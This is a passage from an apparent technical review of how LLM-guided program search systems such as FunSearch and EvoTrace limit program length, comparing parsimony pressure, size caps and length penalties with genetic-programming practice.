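Guo and colleagues conclude that the later iterations removed redundant logic. This is plausible because a language model can target a whole section for deletion, while GP crossover deletes code only by chance. For example, in one EvoTrace edit on a geometry problem, the model removed a final optimisation phase and changed several constants, and the score rose.

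But the study gives two conflicting lengths for the shorter search. If the results table is correct, the code grew with more search instead of shrinking. The shorter search's results were also averaged over five runs, while the longer search has a single result with no measure of variation. The study shows that a longer search can find a better program that is still fairly short, but it's weak evidence that more search makes code shorter.

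### FunSearch's preference for short programs

FunSearch includes a form of parsimony pressure. It groups programs that have the same scores on all the test inputs. To choose a program for the prompt, it first picks a group, favouring higher scores, and then picks a program from that group, favouring shorter ones. Length therefore matters only between programs with identical scores, much as in lexicographic parsimony pressure, but FunSearch can still choose a longer program over a shorter one.

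The formula that Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed appears to contain a sign error. It divides by a negative number, which would favour longer programs. A version that does what they describe is:

chance of choosing a program ∝ exp(−(L − L_min) / (T · L_max))

L is the program's length in characters, L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, and T is a setting called the temperature. The table shows the chances for a group of three programs.

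| Length in characters | Chance with T = 1 | Chance with T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44% | 88% |
| 400 | 36% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.03% |

With T = 1, the preference for shorter programs is mild. The shortest program is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the longest, however much they differ in length. In a group of one 200-character program and 99 programs with 1,000 characters, the short one would be chosen about 2% of the time with T = 1 and 97% of the time with T = 0.1.

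The grouping itself may do more to limit growth. A group's chance of being picked depends on its score, not on how many programs it contains, so a thousand long variants of the same solution don't make groups with other scores less likely to be picked. The long variants still compete with the short programs in their own group.

FunSearch also replaces half of its subpopulations every four hours, restarting each from a single high-scoring program. When scores tie, it picks the older program. The restart removes any long variants that have built up in those subpopulations. If programs tend to grow over time, the older program will usually also be the shorter one.

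Judging by the GP results, this mild preference has an advantage over strict tie-breaking. FunSearch stores every correct program, so code that is useful only in combination with other code could survive until that other code appears. Strict tie-breaking prevents this on +2-MAJORITY. Like strict tie-breaking, though, the preference has little effect when exact ties are rare.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch implicitly encourages concise programs. They cite a program that generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors in only a few lines. This example can't show how much the preference for short programs contributes, because it compares a program with a list of vectors rather than comparing searches with and without that preference. The code could also be short because FunSearch evolves only one function and the model has learned from code written by people.

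### Other ways to limit length

Long programs increase a coding agent's token use because the model has to read them repeatedly. A typical EvoTrace run used about 1.7 million prompt tokens, which are the units in which a model processes text, not the code tokens that van Stein and colleagues counted. The contest runs used about 2.8 times as many prompt tokens as the mathematics runs because their starting programs were much larger. If the model rewrites the whole program each time instead of listing its edits, a longer program also takes more tokens to write.

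Some systems reserve places for programs of different sizes. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a search, based on Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve, for programs that shorten text prompts. The search has six subpopulations, each of which sorts its programs into 48 cells by the complexity of their code and how much they compress the text. Each cell keeps only its best program, so a complex program cannot displace a simple one from a different cell, even if it scores much higher.

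This resembles operator equalisation with a flat target, so the cells may limit average program size in a similar way. But they don't penalise complex code, and a program can still contain lines that do nothing.

Others set a fixed cap. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (2025) uses a method like FunSearch to design codes that can recover a message after losing some of its symbols. It limits each new function to 246 tokens when it uses the model StarCoder2-15B. The limit came from a search over several settings that aimed to find the best codes, not to control growth. A function that reaches the limit before it is complete will probably fail to run, so the cap should work like GP's rule of giving oversized children the worst fitness. The choice of limit doesn't show whether functions crowd just below 246 tokens, as GP populations crowd at a cap.

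### Limits on other learned generators

Crowding at a limit has appeared in a learned system that doesn't evolve programs. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020), one neural network learned to send messages of at most 10 symbols to another so that the two could solve a game. Without a penalty, the sender always used all 10. A penalty shortened messages by 45% on average and made their lengths vary, and the networks still solved the game.

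This looks like a GP population just under its size cap, but the cause may be different because the networks learned through training, not through selection among programs with different numbers of descendants. The result shows that a limit can become the usual length when nothing rewards stopping earlier, and that a modest penalty can prevent this.

A length penalty can also depend on success. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that was told to evolve methods for training language models to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. Six of the ten methods it produced shortened the answers, and the best one cut them from 474 to 336 words on average while the overall score rose from 47.8 to 51.7. The strongest results came from methods that put correctness first and applied pressure on length only under certain conditions. GP researchers have used a similar approach,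 in which size counts only after a program works. However, this study measured the length of the models' answers, not the length of the evolved programs.

Other systems generate the tasks or simulated environments on which an AI system trains. None of these studies measured how a size limit affects such a generator, so any prediction has to come from GP. Tasks could cluster just below the limit if larger ones are more likely to survive selection, perhaps because they are harder. There is less reason to expect this if small tasks survive just as often, though the generator might still tend to make large tasks even without selection favoring them, as the message-sending network did.
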